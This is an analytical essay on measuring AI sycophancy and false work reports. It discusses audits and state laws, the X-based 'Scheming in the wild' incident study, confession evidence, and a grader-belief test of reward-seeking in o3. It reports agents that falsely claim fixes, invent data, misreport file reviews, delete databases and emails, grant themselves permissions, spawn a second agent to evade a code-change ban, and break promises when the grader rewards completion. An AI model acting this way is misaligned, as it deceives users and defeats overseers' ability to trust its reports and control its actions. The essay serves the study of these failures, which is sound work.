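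The comparison was still uneven because Anthropic had built its harness for Claude. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3, made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, most often by saying they were using a tool and then ending their turn without doing so. In a user's screenshot, this would look like a false claim of work. Anthropic attributed the errors almost entirely to its harness and believed they had little effect on the sycophancy results.

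Anthropic also warned that the absolute scores were meaningless because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. The exercise is therefore good evidence that sycophancy occurred in both companies' models, but not of how often their users encountered it.

### Permission, payment and time

Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR said that both sides understood this as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private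 information, and it asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's openness about these terms helps readers decide how far to trust the report, but it can't reveal evaluations that a company blocked or never allowed. Published audits may therefore have the same selection bias as postmortems. Researchers who test the public product avoid this problem but see much less.

Auditors also often have little time. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra, and a short audit can easily miss rare behaviour.

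An auditor that depends on a company's fees may worry about losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want staff to wait before moving between auditing and industry. For the most demanding audits, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

Auditors may also have to rely on a grader built by one of the audited companies. For example, Claude scored both Claude and OpenAI's models. Anthropic hid each model's identity from the grader, except in the rare cases where a model's output revealed it, but Claude could still give higher scores to replies written in its own style. An auditor can reduce this risk by having people check a sample or another company's model score the same transcripts.

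Even a good audit goes out of date. An audit of Claude Code from February 2026 would have predated the three changes that Anthropic later blamed for the tool's decline. The study of 11 models appeared in Science in March 2026, the month after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it and Anthropic published their joint exercise. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

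### Levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean three weeks of testing or years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear.

| Level | Time and typical access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
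| 2, moderate | Months or more; samples of training and test logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

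METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits level 1 fairly well. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum for advanced AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They didn't expect level 3 to be feasible before early 2027, or level 4 before late 2027. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

Level 2 audits would be the most useful improvement for the proxy behaviour that most users meet. Auditors at this level rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, so they could check system card figures that outsiders can't recompute. They might have caught the wrong Impossible Tasks numbers in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 before the company did. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one people are using. The two highest levels mainly add protection against a company that tries to deceive its auditors,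 which matters more for verifying an arms-control treaty than for checking a reported sycophancy rate.

Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out this kind of assessment and could benefit if companies commissioned more of it. That is a reason for caution about the recommendation to expand auditing, although the paper is candid about what each level can't detect.

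The proposed audits would cover errors that harm users because a system pursued the wrong goal, which is close to a definition of proxy behaviour. But the paper focuses mainly on serious harm. Its contributors compared their categories with 300 recorded AI incidents and acknowledged that the categories left out cases without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a machine-learning book. Most flattery and false reports of finished work would probably be left out too.

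### What the law requires

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must commission an audit every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor must assess whether the company has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the law.

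The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses some of the objections about payment. Its engrossed text, which predates its final passage, lets developers pay their auditors but forbids payment that depends on the result. It also bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses the auditor and may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material from the published report.

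The audit's scope is much too narrow to cover ordinary proxy behaviour. The same text requires companies to manage "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An agent that broke into other companies' computers to raise its test score might qualify if it did enough damage. A developer could pass the audit even if its assistant flattered every user and falsely reported half its work as finished.

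Even the law's ban on false statements wouldn't help much, because it covers statements about catastrophic risk and the company's plan for managing it. A false sycophancy rate in a system card would not normally break the ban, though it might break other laws.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes California's and New York's earlier laws on advanced AI as similarly focused on the most severe harms. Neither law requires an independent audit.

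California passed two further laws in September 2026. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that they are the first of their kind in the country. According to Ramos, SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also lists the latter as a law on registering auditors.

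The register in AB 1405 would not itself require any audits. In their analyses of the bill's 2025 version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee both define a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires. Unless later amendments changed this, AB 1405 would apply to an audit of flattery only if California passed another law requiring one. Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as a distinct and currently unregulated harm, and suggest that regulators require developers to undergo behavioural audits, using measures like theirs, before releasing a model.

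## Whether public reports can show how often a behaviour occurs

AI companies could count how often their assistants flatter people or misreport their own work, but they publish few such figures. Outside auditors rarely get to read real conversations, so the public mostly has to rely on users' posts. Some researchers believe that enough posts can show roughly how common a behaviour is, or at least whether it is becoming more common. Sceptics reply that posts can show neither without a count of how many conversations there were in total.

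Both sides could accept a simple model of how cases end up in a collection of reports:

reports = interactions × behaviour rate × chance that a user notices and shares a case × chance that the collector finds it

Suppose an assistant carries out 100 million tasks a month and misreports its work in one of every 10,000. Users post about one in 1,000 of those cases, and a researcher finds half of the posts, which gives five reports. If any one of the four factors doubles, the researcher will find ten reports but can't tell from the count which factor doubled.

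To calculate the behaviour rate from the number of reports, a researcher needs values for the other three factors, which are usage, detection and sharing. To detect a trend, the researcher only needs those factors to stay constant. They then cancel out when the researcher compares two months, so twice as many reports means twice the rate, even if users post only a tiny fraction of cases. This is the best argument for using public reports, but the three factors rarely stay constant. If each grows by 70%, the number of reports rises almost fivefold (1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 ≈ 4.9) even though the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

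### What a screenshot can show

The assistant in the earlier example gives a billion responses a day, or 30 billion over 30 days. Suppose users share only one in every 10,000 occurrences of a behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in one in a million responses, it occurs 30,000 times and leads to three posts on average, so the chance of at least one post is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. If it occurs in one in a hundred responses, it occurs 300 million times and leads to about 30,000 posts, so at least one post is practically certain.

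The higher of these two rates is 10,000 times the lower. Someone who considered them equally likely, and then learned that a post existed, should raise the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 51%.

Researchers can learn a lot about how often a behaviour occurs by counting public posts about it, if they know how likely people are to post when they encounter it. But they seldom know this, and the likelihood probably varies a great deal between behaviours. People are much more likely to post about an agent that deleted their photographs than about flattery they enjoyed, so a ranking of behaviours by number of posts partly reflects how likely people are to post about each one.

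An absence of posts can be more informative. Suppose an assistant gives a billion replies a day, and for a month nobody posts about a fault users could hardly miss, such as replies in the wrong language. Even if users posted about only one case in ten million, a fault in one reply in a hundred should have produced about 30 posts, so the real rate is almost certainly lower. Public reports can therefore put a rough upper limit on the rate of conspicuous behaviour, but not on the rate of flattery that users don't notice.

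### Counting incidents on X

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, is an unusually ambitious attempt to find a trend in public posts. The study collected posts from X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception, misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

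The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, cut these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the strength of evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5, the level at which a worrying explanation seems more plausible than an innocent one. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

They were looking for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, a much broader category that requires only covertness or an unintended goal. This category overlaps with proxy behaviour. In one incident, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard, then invented data to make the fix appear to work. In another, an AI presented results from trading tests it had never run.

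But many of the incidents, such as agents deleting emails or giving themselves extra permissions, need not involve a proxy for helpfulness. The study is also a poor source on flattery, because its grader has instructions to discount conversations in which the user seems paranoid or conspiratorial. This would remove some of the most harmful cases.

The number of incidents grew much faster than the number of posts.

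| | October 12 – November 12 | February 9 – March 12 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

Incidents per screened post rose 2.94-fold, whereas the ratio should have stayed about the same if people had only been talking more about AI misbehaviour. In a statistical model fitted to all 152 days, incidents grew by about 47% a month. When the researchers allowed for the volume of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI, the estimate fell to roughly 27% a month. That is still far too much to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show which of the four factors grew.

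### How many of the incidents were real

To check the grader, two experts scored 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their combined scores was 0.77, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out is higher than the agreement between the experts. The comparison slightly favours the model, because combining two experts' scores averages out some of their individual errors, and because the researchers had picked Opus 4.6 from nine models for doing best on these same 52 posts.

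The test also can't show how often the grader wrongly accepts a post. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they had identified, but in the full collection only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. When nearly all posts are irrelevant, even a tiny error rate produces many false incidents. If the grader wrongly accepted 0.3% of the 183,420 posts, those errors would account for about 550 of the 895 credible reports.

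Fifty-two posts are far too few to rule this out. Even if all of them had been irrelevant and the grader had rejected every one, its error rate could still have been above 5%. Ruling out an error rate of 0.3% would take about 1,000 irrelevant posts with no mistakes.

In the study's first month, only about 0.2% of screened posts scored 5 or more, so the grader can't have wrongly accepted 0.3% of posts that month. A steady error rate can't explain the rise in incidents either. If the grader wrongly accepted 0.15% of posts throughout, and each mistake became a separate incident, about 47 of the first month's 65 incidents and about 80 of the last month's 319 would be false. Real incidents would still have risen from about 18 to 239, or about thirteenfold.

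Steady errors would therefore exaggerate the number of incidents but understate the increase. The errors could exaggerate the increase only if the posts changed in a way that misled the grader more often. This could have happened if more posts showed agents carrying out tasks, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction can look as if it is defying it.

The total also depends heavily on the minimum score for inclusion. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the minimum to 6 would have removed almost three-quarters of them. The study does not report whether the 182 higher-scoring incidents increased at the same pace. If they did, the case for a real trend would be stronger, because weak evidence could not explain the increase.

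The study also counted some duplicates as separate incidents. The software grouped five posts about the coding service Replit, and the researchers split them into five incidents. By their own descriptions, two of the posts concern the deletion of the same database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and one is a round-up of several companies' failures. The database deletion also appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, almost three months before the study period began. A handful of such errors hardly affects a total of 698, but the researchers manually reviewed only groups of three or more posts, so they could have missed others.

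### Whether agents explain the rise

Even if every incident were real, wider use of agents could account for the 2.94-fold increase. Agents can take actions such as deleting a database, which leave much better evidence than an alarming reply from a chatbot. In an invented example, 2% of screened posts about agents score 5 or more, compared with 0.05% of posts about chatbots. If agents' share of the posts grows from 8% to 29%, the overall proportion scoring 5 or more rises from about 0.21% to 0.62%. This is roughly the increase reported in the study, with no change in how either kind of assistant behaves.

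Comparing the number of reported incidents with the number of other posts about AI corrects for people talking more about AI, but not for people giving more of their work to agents. Correcting for that would require figures for agent use.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a more specific version of this objection in *AI Reality Check*, an episode of his podcast (Newport, 2026). He attributes the rise to OpenClaw, a free framework that lets people build their own agents and give them access to their computers. He dates its launch to January 25, 2026, around the time the number of incidents began to climb. He also argues that the biggest spike, in late February, came from many people posting about a single event, which Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, had described. She said her OpenClaw agent deleted emails from her inbox while she tried and failed to stop it from her phone.

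The explanation of the spike is probably wrong, because the study counted the 112 posts it found about Yue's inbox as one incident. Merging those posts accounts for 111 of the 197-post difference between the 895 reports and the 698 incidents. The study may have missed some duplicates, and Yue's story could also have prompted other people to post their own mishaps. The number of separate incidents would then have risen because users were more willing to share them.

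Newport also says that all the examples in the Guardian's article on the study involved OpenClaw. But one, in which an agent got around a ban on changing code by starting a second agent, appears to match a case the study attributes to Google's Gemini in a coding tool.

Newport's broader point about OpenClaw is harder to dismiss. The study lists it as a November 2025 release, but large numbers of people started using it around the date Newport gives, which is the date that matters. To explain all the growth in incidents beyond the growth in screened posts, OpenClaw would have to account for about 208 of the 319 incidents in the final month, or 65%. The researchers already searched for product names, including OpenClaw, when they merged duplicates, so they could probably settle much of the argument by publishing monthly figures that exclude OpenClaw.

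Even if Newport is right, the number of incidents may have risen. That number is the number of interactions multiplied by the behaviour rate, so a popular new product can raise it without any change in the rate. The number of incidents matters to people who have to repair the damage, but judging whether training has made assistants more deceptive requires the rate, and the rise in posts is much weaker evidence about the rate than about the number of incidents.

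Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their method can't determine how inclined models are to scheme or reliably track changes in that inclination, and they accept that more agents, heavier use or different reporting habits could explain the 4.9-fold rise. Elsewhere they are less careful and suggest that the data can indicate whether scheming is becoming more or less common.

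News coverage often dropped the caution. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists articles about the study, including one from The News International headlined "AI chatbots getting worse at following instructions, new study warns". The database classified the study's findings themselves as an AI incident. In August it added another entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), about newer figures from the same project. Anyone counting entries in the database would count the project twice, in addition to any of its incidents that the database had already recorded.

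The newer figures are another reason to be wary of the trend. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. June's total must have been somewhere above 150, or about half the 319 recorded between February 9 and March 12. Unless the method changed, the number of incidents fell by about half by June and then nearly doubled in July.

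New models may have behaved differently, but assistants in general are unlikely to have improved and deteriorated that quickly. News coverage may have contributed. OpenAI's agents attacked the software repository Hugging Face in July, and users who had read about rogue agents may have been more likely to recognise misbehaviour in their own and post about it. Eastern Eye also reports that software developers posted most of the year's cases, so a change in their habits could change the total substantially.

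Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, acknowledges that the data are partial but defends the figures on the grounds that no other comprehensive public monitoring system exists. That is a good reason to keep collecting the posts, but it doesn't make up for the lack of figures on how many people use agents and how readily they report problems.

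### What medicine and aviation do with reports

The researchers also defend their approach by comparing it with the Yellow Card scheme, which British doctors and patients use to report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator, the MHRA. The regulator can't be sure that every report is reliable, but the reports are still useful. The comparison is a good argument for taking unverified reports seriously, but medicines regulators are careful about what they infer from the number of reports.

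A Yellow Card report requires only a suspicion that a medicine caused the problem, and the MHRA doesn't learn how many other patients had the same reaction but didn't report it. In a 2006 review of 37 studies of under-reporting in several countries, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. The figure ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies, so between 2% and 18% of reactions were reported. Because those shares differ ninefold, no single multiplier can convert the number of reports into the number of cases.

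Regulators get around part of this problem by comparing reports with one another. Suppose a new drug has 1,000 reports, of which 20 describe liver failure. For all other drugs combined, 1,000 reports out of 500,000 describe it. Liver failure therefore makes up 2% of the new drug's reports and 0.2% of the others, and dividing the first figure by the second gives what statisticians call a proportional reporting ratio:

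(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 500,000) = 10

If doctors are unusually keen to report any problem with the new drug, reports of liver failure and of other problems should both increase, so the ratio between them should stay about the same. The ratio can still mislead, for instance if a newspaper story linking the drug to liver failure prompts more reports of it. Regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, and get a denominator from other sources, such as the number of prescriptions or the medical records of people who took the drug.

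Researchers could do something similar with complaints about AI. If false claims of finished work made up 20% of complaints about one coding agent and 5% of complaints about its competitors, someone should investigate, even though neither figure would measure how often the agents make such claims. Shaffer Shane and colleagues came close to this method by dividing incidents by screened posts, but they compared different months rather than different products over the same period. Anything that changed between October and March, including the arrival of OpenClaw, could therefore have affected their ratio.

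They also compare this with aviation, where reports of near misses can give warning before a disaster. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person involved reports them promptly. NASA's analysts look for fixable problems, such as a confusing instruction or runway marking, and can alert the people responsible on the basis of a single clear report.

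NASA warns against using the number of reports to infer how common a problem is, but it does treat that number as a minimum. If 50 pilots report straying from their assigned altitude, it probably happened at least 50 times. The number of posts on X is a less reliable minimum, because the person posting may be joking, repeating someone else's story or misreading an ordinary mistake, and the researchers don't routinely contact people to check.

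The incentives also differ, since a pilot can gain protection from penalties by filing a dull report, while a user of X gets attention for a dramatic one. Professional developers may also be unable to post because their employers' code is confidential. A protected channel for reporting AI failures would probably bring in more undramatic cases, but the companies would still have to provide the number of interactions.

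### Counting conversations instead

A researcher with access to a company's conversations can estimate how often a behaviour occurs by drawing a random sample and calculating the share of conversations that show it, without relying on users to notice and share the problem. Some system cards include production figures calculated this way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, applies the method to something closer to flattery.

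In one study, a Claude model examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the assistant will lead someone to a distorted view of reality, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. The risk was severe in about one conversation in 1,300 for views of reality, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms were much more common, appearing in roughly one conversation in 50 to one in 70. Rates were higher than average in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

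The clearest overlap with proxy behaviour is in conversations where Claude enthusiastically endorsed people's beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a special identity. Users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so few of these cases are likely to appear in public complaints.

Sampling error hardly matters with so many conversations. One in 1,300 corresponds to about 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations, and sampling error alone would put the true rate between about one in 1,230 and one in 1,380. Grading errors matter far more. If the grader wrongly flagged just 0.05% of harmless conversations, about 750 of the 1,150 would be false positives. Knowing the total number of conversations therefore doesn't remove the problem of grading errors, which 52 test posts couldn't solve for the study of X.

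The study also measured only the potential for harm within a conversation, and didn't follow people to see what they later believed or did. It covers consumers' use of one company's assistant, so ChatGPT's rate could be quite different. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations to repeat the grading.

The researchers found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend is less reliable than the overall rates because it comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback. The kinds of people who gave feedback, or their reasons for doing so, may have changed over the year. The researchers couldn't establish why the figure rose. Drawing a new random sample every few months and using the same grader to score all of them would measure the trend much better.

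## Whether a reported act shows a learned proxy or an ordinary fault

Even an exact rate of false progress reports would not show why agents make them. A coding agent may announce that a bug is fixed because training rewarded replies that sounded finished, which would make this proxy behaviour. It may also do so because it misread the code, misunderstood the request, followed an instruction the user couldn't see, or lost information because of a software fault. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against attributing goals to an AI system before ruling out more ordinary explanations for its behaviour.

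### One false report of a fix

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and told the user that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only when challenged, and found that the code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment.

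The agent had changed the code, but its claim was false. It may have learned in training to claim success without checking, or it may have overlooked the comments. It could have thought its job was only to add the code, whether or not the server then worked. The harness could have included an instruction to skip lengthy checks, or failed to pass on an error message. These explanations predict different behaviour under changed conditions.

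| Explanation | In another harness | Without memory or earlier messages | Over repeated runs | After training with a different reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned proxy | Continues, perhaps at a different rate | Continues | Recurs, especially when the fix is hard to check | Becomes rarer if the reward stops favouring confident claims |
| Mistake about the code | Continues | Little change | Recurs on difficult code | Becomes rarer only if the model learns to check its work better |
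| Misunderstood request | Continues | Stops if earlier messages caused the confusion | Recurs until the user rewords the request | Little change |
| Hidden instruction | Stops, unless the new harness has a similar one | Stops only if the instruction was in memory | Recurs | Little change |
| Software fault | Usually stops | Stops if the fault affected memory | May come and go with the version or server | No change |

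Changing the harness is the easiest of these tests for an outsider to run. It would help identify causes like the ones Anthropic confirmed in Claude Code in 2026, but it can't distinguish a learned proxy from a mistake about the code.

Such mistakes are common. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), a study of coding agents' reasoning, found that 13.5% of their claims about existing code and 14.7% of their predictions about new code were faulty, compared with 5.5% of their claims about the task. The tasks came with detailed descriptions, so agents may misunderstand a request more often when a user types one vague sentence.

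Honest mistakes can produce a long run of false successes and no false failures, because agents keep working until they judge that they have finished. Such a run therefore need not come from training. Suppose an agent attempts 100 fixes, of which 80 work, and judges each one correctly 90% of the time. It wrongly rejects 8 working fixes and keeps working on them, and it wrongly accepts 2 broken ones and reports them as fixed. The user sees 2 false successes and no false failures, even though the agent was equally likely to misjudge a working fix and a broken one.

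### Claims that contradict the agent's own record

When an agent says it has read a file that it never opened, a mistake about code is a less plausible explanation. Smyth and colleagues tested this by asking 12 models to review collections of 100 or more files, all small enough to fit in the models' working context. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

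Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This is hard to explain as miscounting, though an agent could lose track of a few files among hundreds.

The eight commercial models ran in four companies' coding tools, or harnesses, so no single bug or hidden instruction is likely to account for the results. But none of the 12 models ran in two harnesses, and the harness can greatly affect a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 5 never handed work to subagents (helper agents that take on part of a job) unless the prompt required it, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs. This apparent difference in training may come from the harness. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report alleging that Claude Code silently told Opus 5, and only Opus 5, not to use subagents unless the user had asked.

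A second experiment, with six models, shows that learned habits and instructions can both affect the same behaviour. Requiring agents to use subagents, instead of forbidding it, cut false claims of a complete review from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs, mainly because more reviews were complete. Among the incomplete reviews, the share that misled the user, by a false claim or by silence, rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

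Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have produced the false claims. Graders may have been unable to tell completed work from a convincing report of it. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so they never had to learn the difference. The experiments tested neither explanation. OpenAI has attributed similar false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. Its later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the runs where the review was incomplete. The new reward may have been too weak or too narrow, or the original diagnosis may have been incomplete.

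### Why a confession is weak evidence

Many viral posts seem to settle the cause by having the assistant explain itself. In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted user Jason Lemkin's live database. 80 Level quotes the agent as saying it ran a command without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty".

The agent made this confession "when pushed", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Goedecke recalls in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even asked it for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team. A sycophantic assistant tends to agree with accusations, so the confession may itself be proxy behaviour.

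The model also lacks the information it would need to explain why it acted. It can reread the conversation and the commands it ran, but it has no record of the rewards that shaped it. Language models learn from what people write, so "I panicked" may just imitate what a person would say after deleting a database. The agent was also wrong about something much easier to check. According to Fortune (2025), it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered it.

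A model's confession is weak evidence if the model would often confess anyway. Suppose an accused model admits to cutting corners 90% of the time when it had learned to do so and 80% of the time when it had made an honest mistake. Someone who thought the two causes equally likely should raise the probability of a learned shortcut only from 50% to 53%. Researchers could measure the rate of false confessions by accusing models of cutting corners in conversations where the work was sound.

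Reasoning the model wrote before anyone accused it is better evidence, though still incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which models changed their answers because of a hint but acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in only about 20–30% of cases.

A confession can still be useful if it points to something others can check. When the agent in the database case said that its code discarded every command, anyone with the code could confirm it. The discarded commands explained why the fix had failed, but not why the agent had called it a success. Yang, He and colleagues used agents' admissions to find 395 disputed claims, then compared each claim with the record of the work. In 56 cases, the record was not enough to establish what had happened. Of the remaining 339 claims, 25 were unsupported explanations of technical problems, which is another reason not to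 accept an agent's account of a cause without checking it.

### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised research into scheming, and much of their criticism also applies to reports of proxy behaviour. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without working out how often a suitable combination of signs would occur by chance.

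The psychologist Herbert Terrace was at first enthusiastic about ape signing. But when he recorded and counted the signs of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Terrace also considered whether the animals had learned that making many signs brought food or tickling sooner.

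Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in the well-known story that GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived them into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

They also object that many studies have no proper control condition. Showing that a model sometimes behaves badly is not enough, because any system with some randomness will fall short of perfect behaviour. One study of cheating at chess, for example, counted unexpected moves as hacks, though they might just have been bad moves. A control for the database case would give the agent a similar bug with an easy, visible test of whether the fix worked. If the false claims of success stopped, the agent was probably mistaken in the original case. If they continued despite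 a failing test, they would be hard to explain as a mistake about the code.

The third relevant objection is to mentalistic language, which describes a model as if it had beliefs and intentions. Calling the false report a lie implies that the agent knew the true state of the code and concealed it, but the log shows only that the report was wrong. Calling it a learned proxy assumes less, since the model need not know that it is misleading anyone, and a learned proxy was also the mundane explanation in Nim's case.

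Defenders of anecdotes can reply that nobody designs a control for a behaviour they haven't noticed. OpenAI included the goblin words in its investigation only because a researcher had seen them a few times. Anecdotes are also quick, which matters when companies replace their models every few months. Summerfield and colleagues partly accept both points. They agree that striking examples can highlight risks and that early publication is sometimes justified, but they think the field now favours speed too heavily. They compare a single incident to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out. Only a pattern of such calls would show whether the player was cheating. The defenders' arguments are persuasive reasons to collect reports, including the posts on X that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience gathered, and to test the behaviour they describe, but they don't help establish its cause.

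### Changing what a model believes about its grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research have developed a test that can separate some of these explanations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Changing those beliefs should therefore change what a reward-seeking model does.

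Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because a model may not believe it or may suspect a test. The researchers instead had another AI model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated an invented preference as fact. They then trained the model under study on these documents, much as it had first been trained on ordinary text. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on it, because the model under study might then have just copied the behaviour.

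Giving a model a single new belief produces an ambiguous result. Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in code, and the model starts using it. The model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like compact code too. In a similar case from early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

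The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of the same model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style A and the leadership prefers style B, while the other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure is:

grader gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of A when the leadership prefers A)

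A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the leadership. Both copies do the same tasks in the same harness, so a software fault, hidden instruction or unclear request should affect them about equally and produce no gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

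They then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
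| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Its behaviour changed much more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. We would expect this if the model had already come to assume that finishing the task would be rewarded.

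The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority every time, but on three other tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one coding style, the average grader gap for one of these models was 86 points with that training and 33 without it. For the other, it was 15 points with the training and 2 without it.

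These results are good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward. They don't show how the released o3 behaves, because it had further training. They also come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The document training could have had side effects, but these would explain the growing gap only if they differed between early and late versions.

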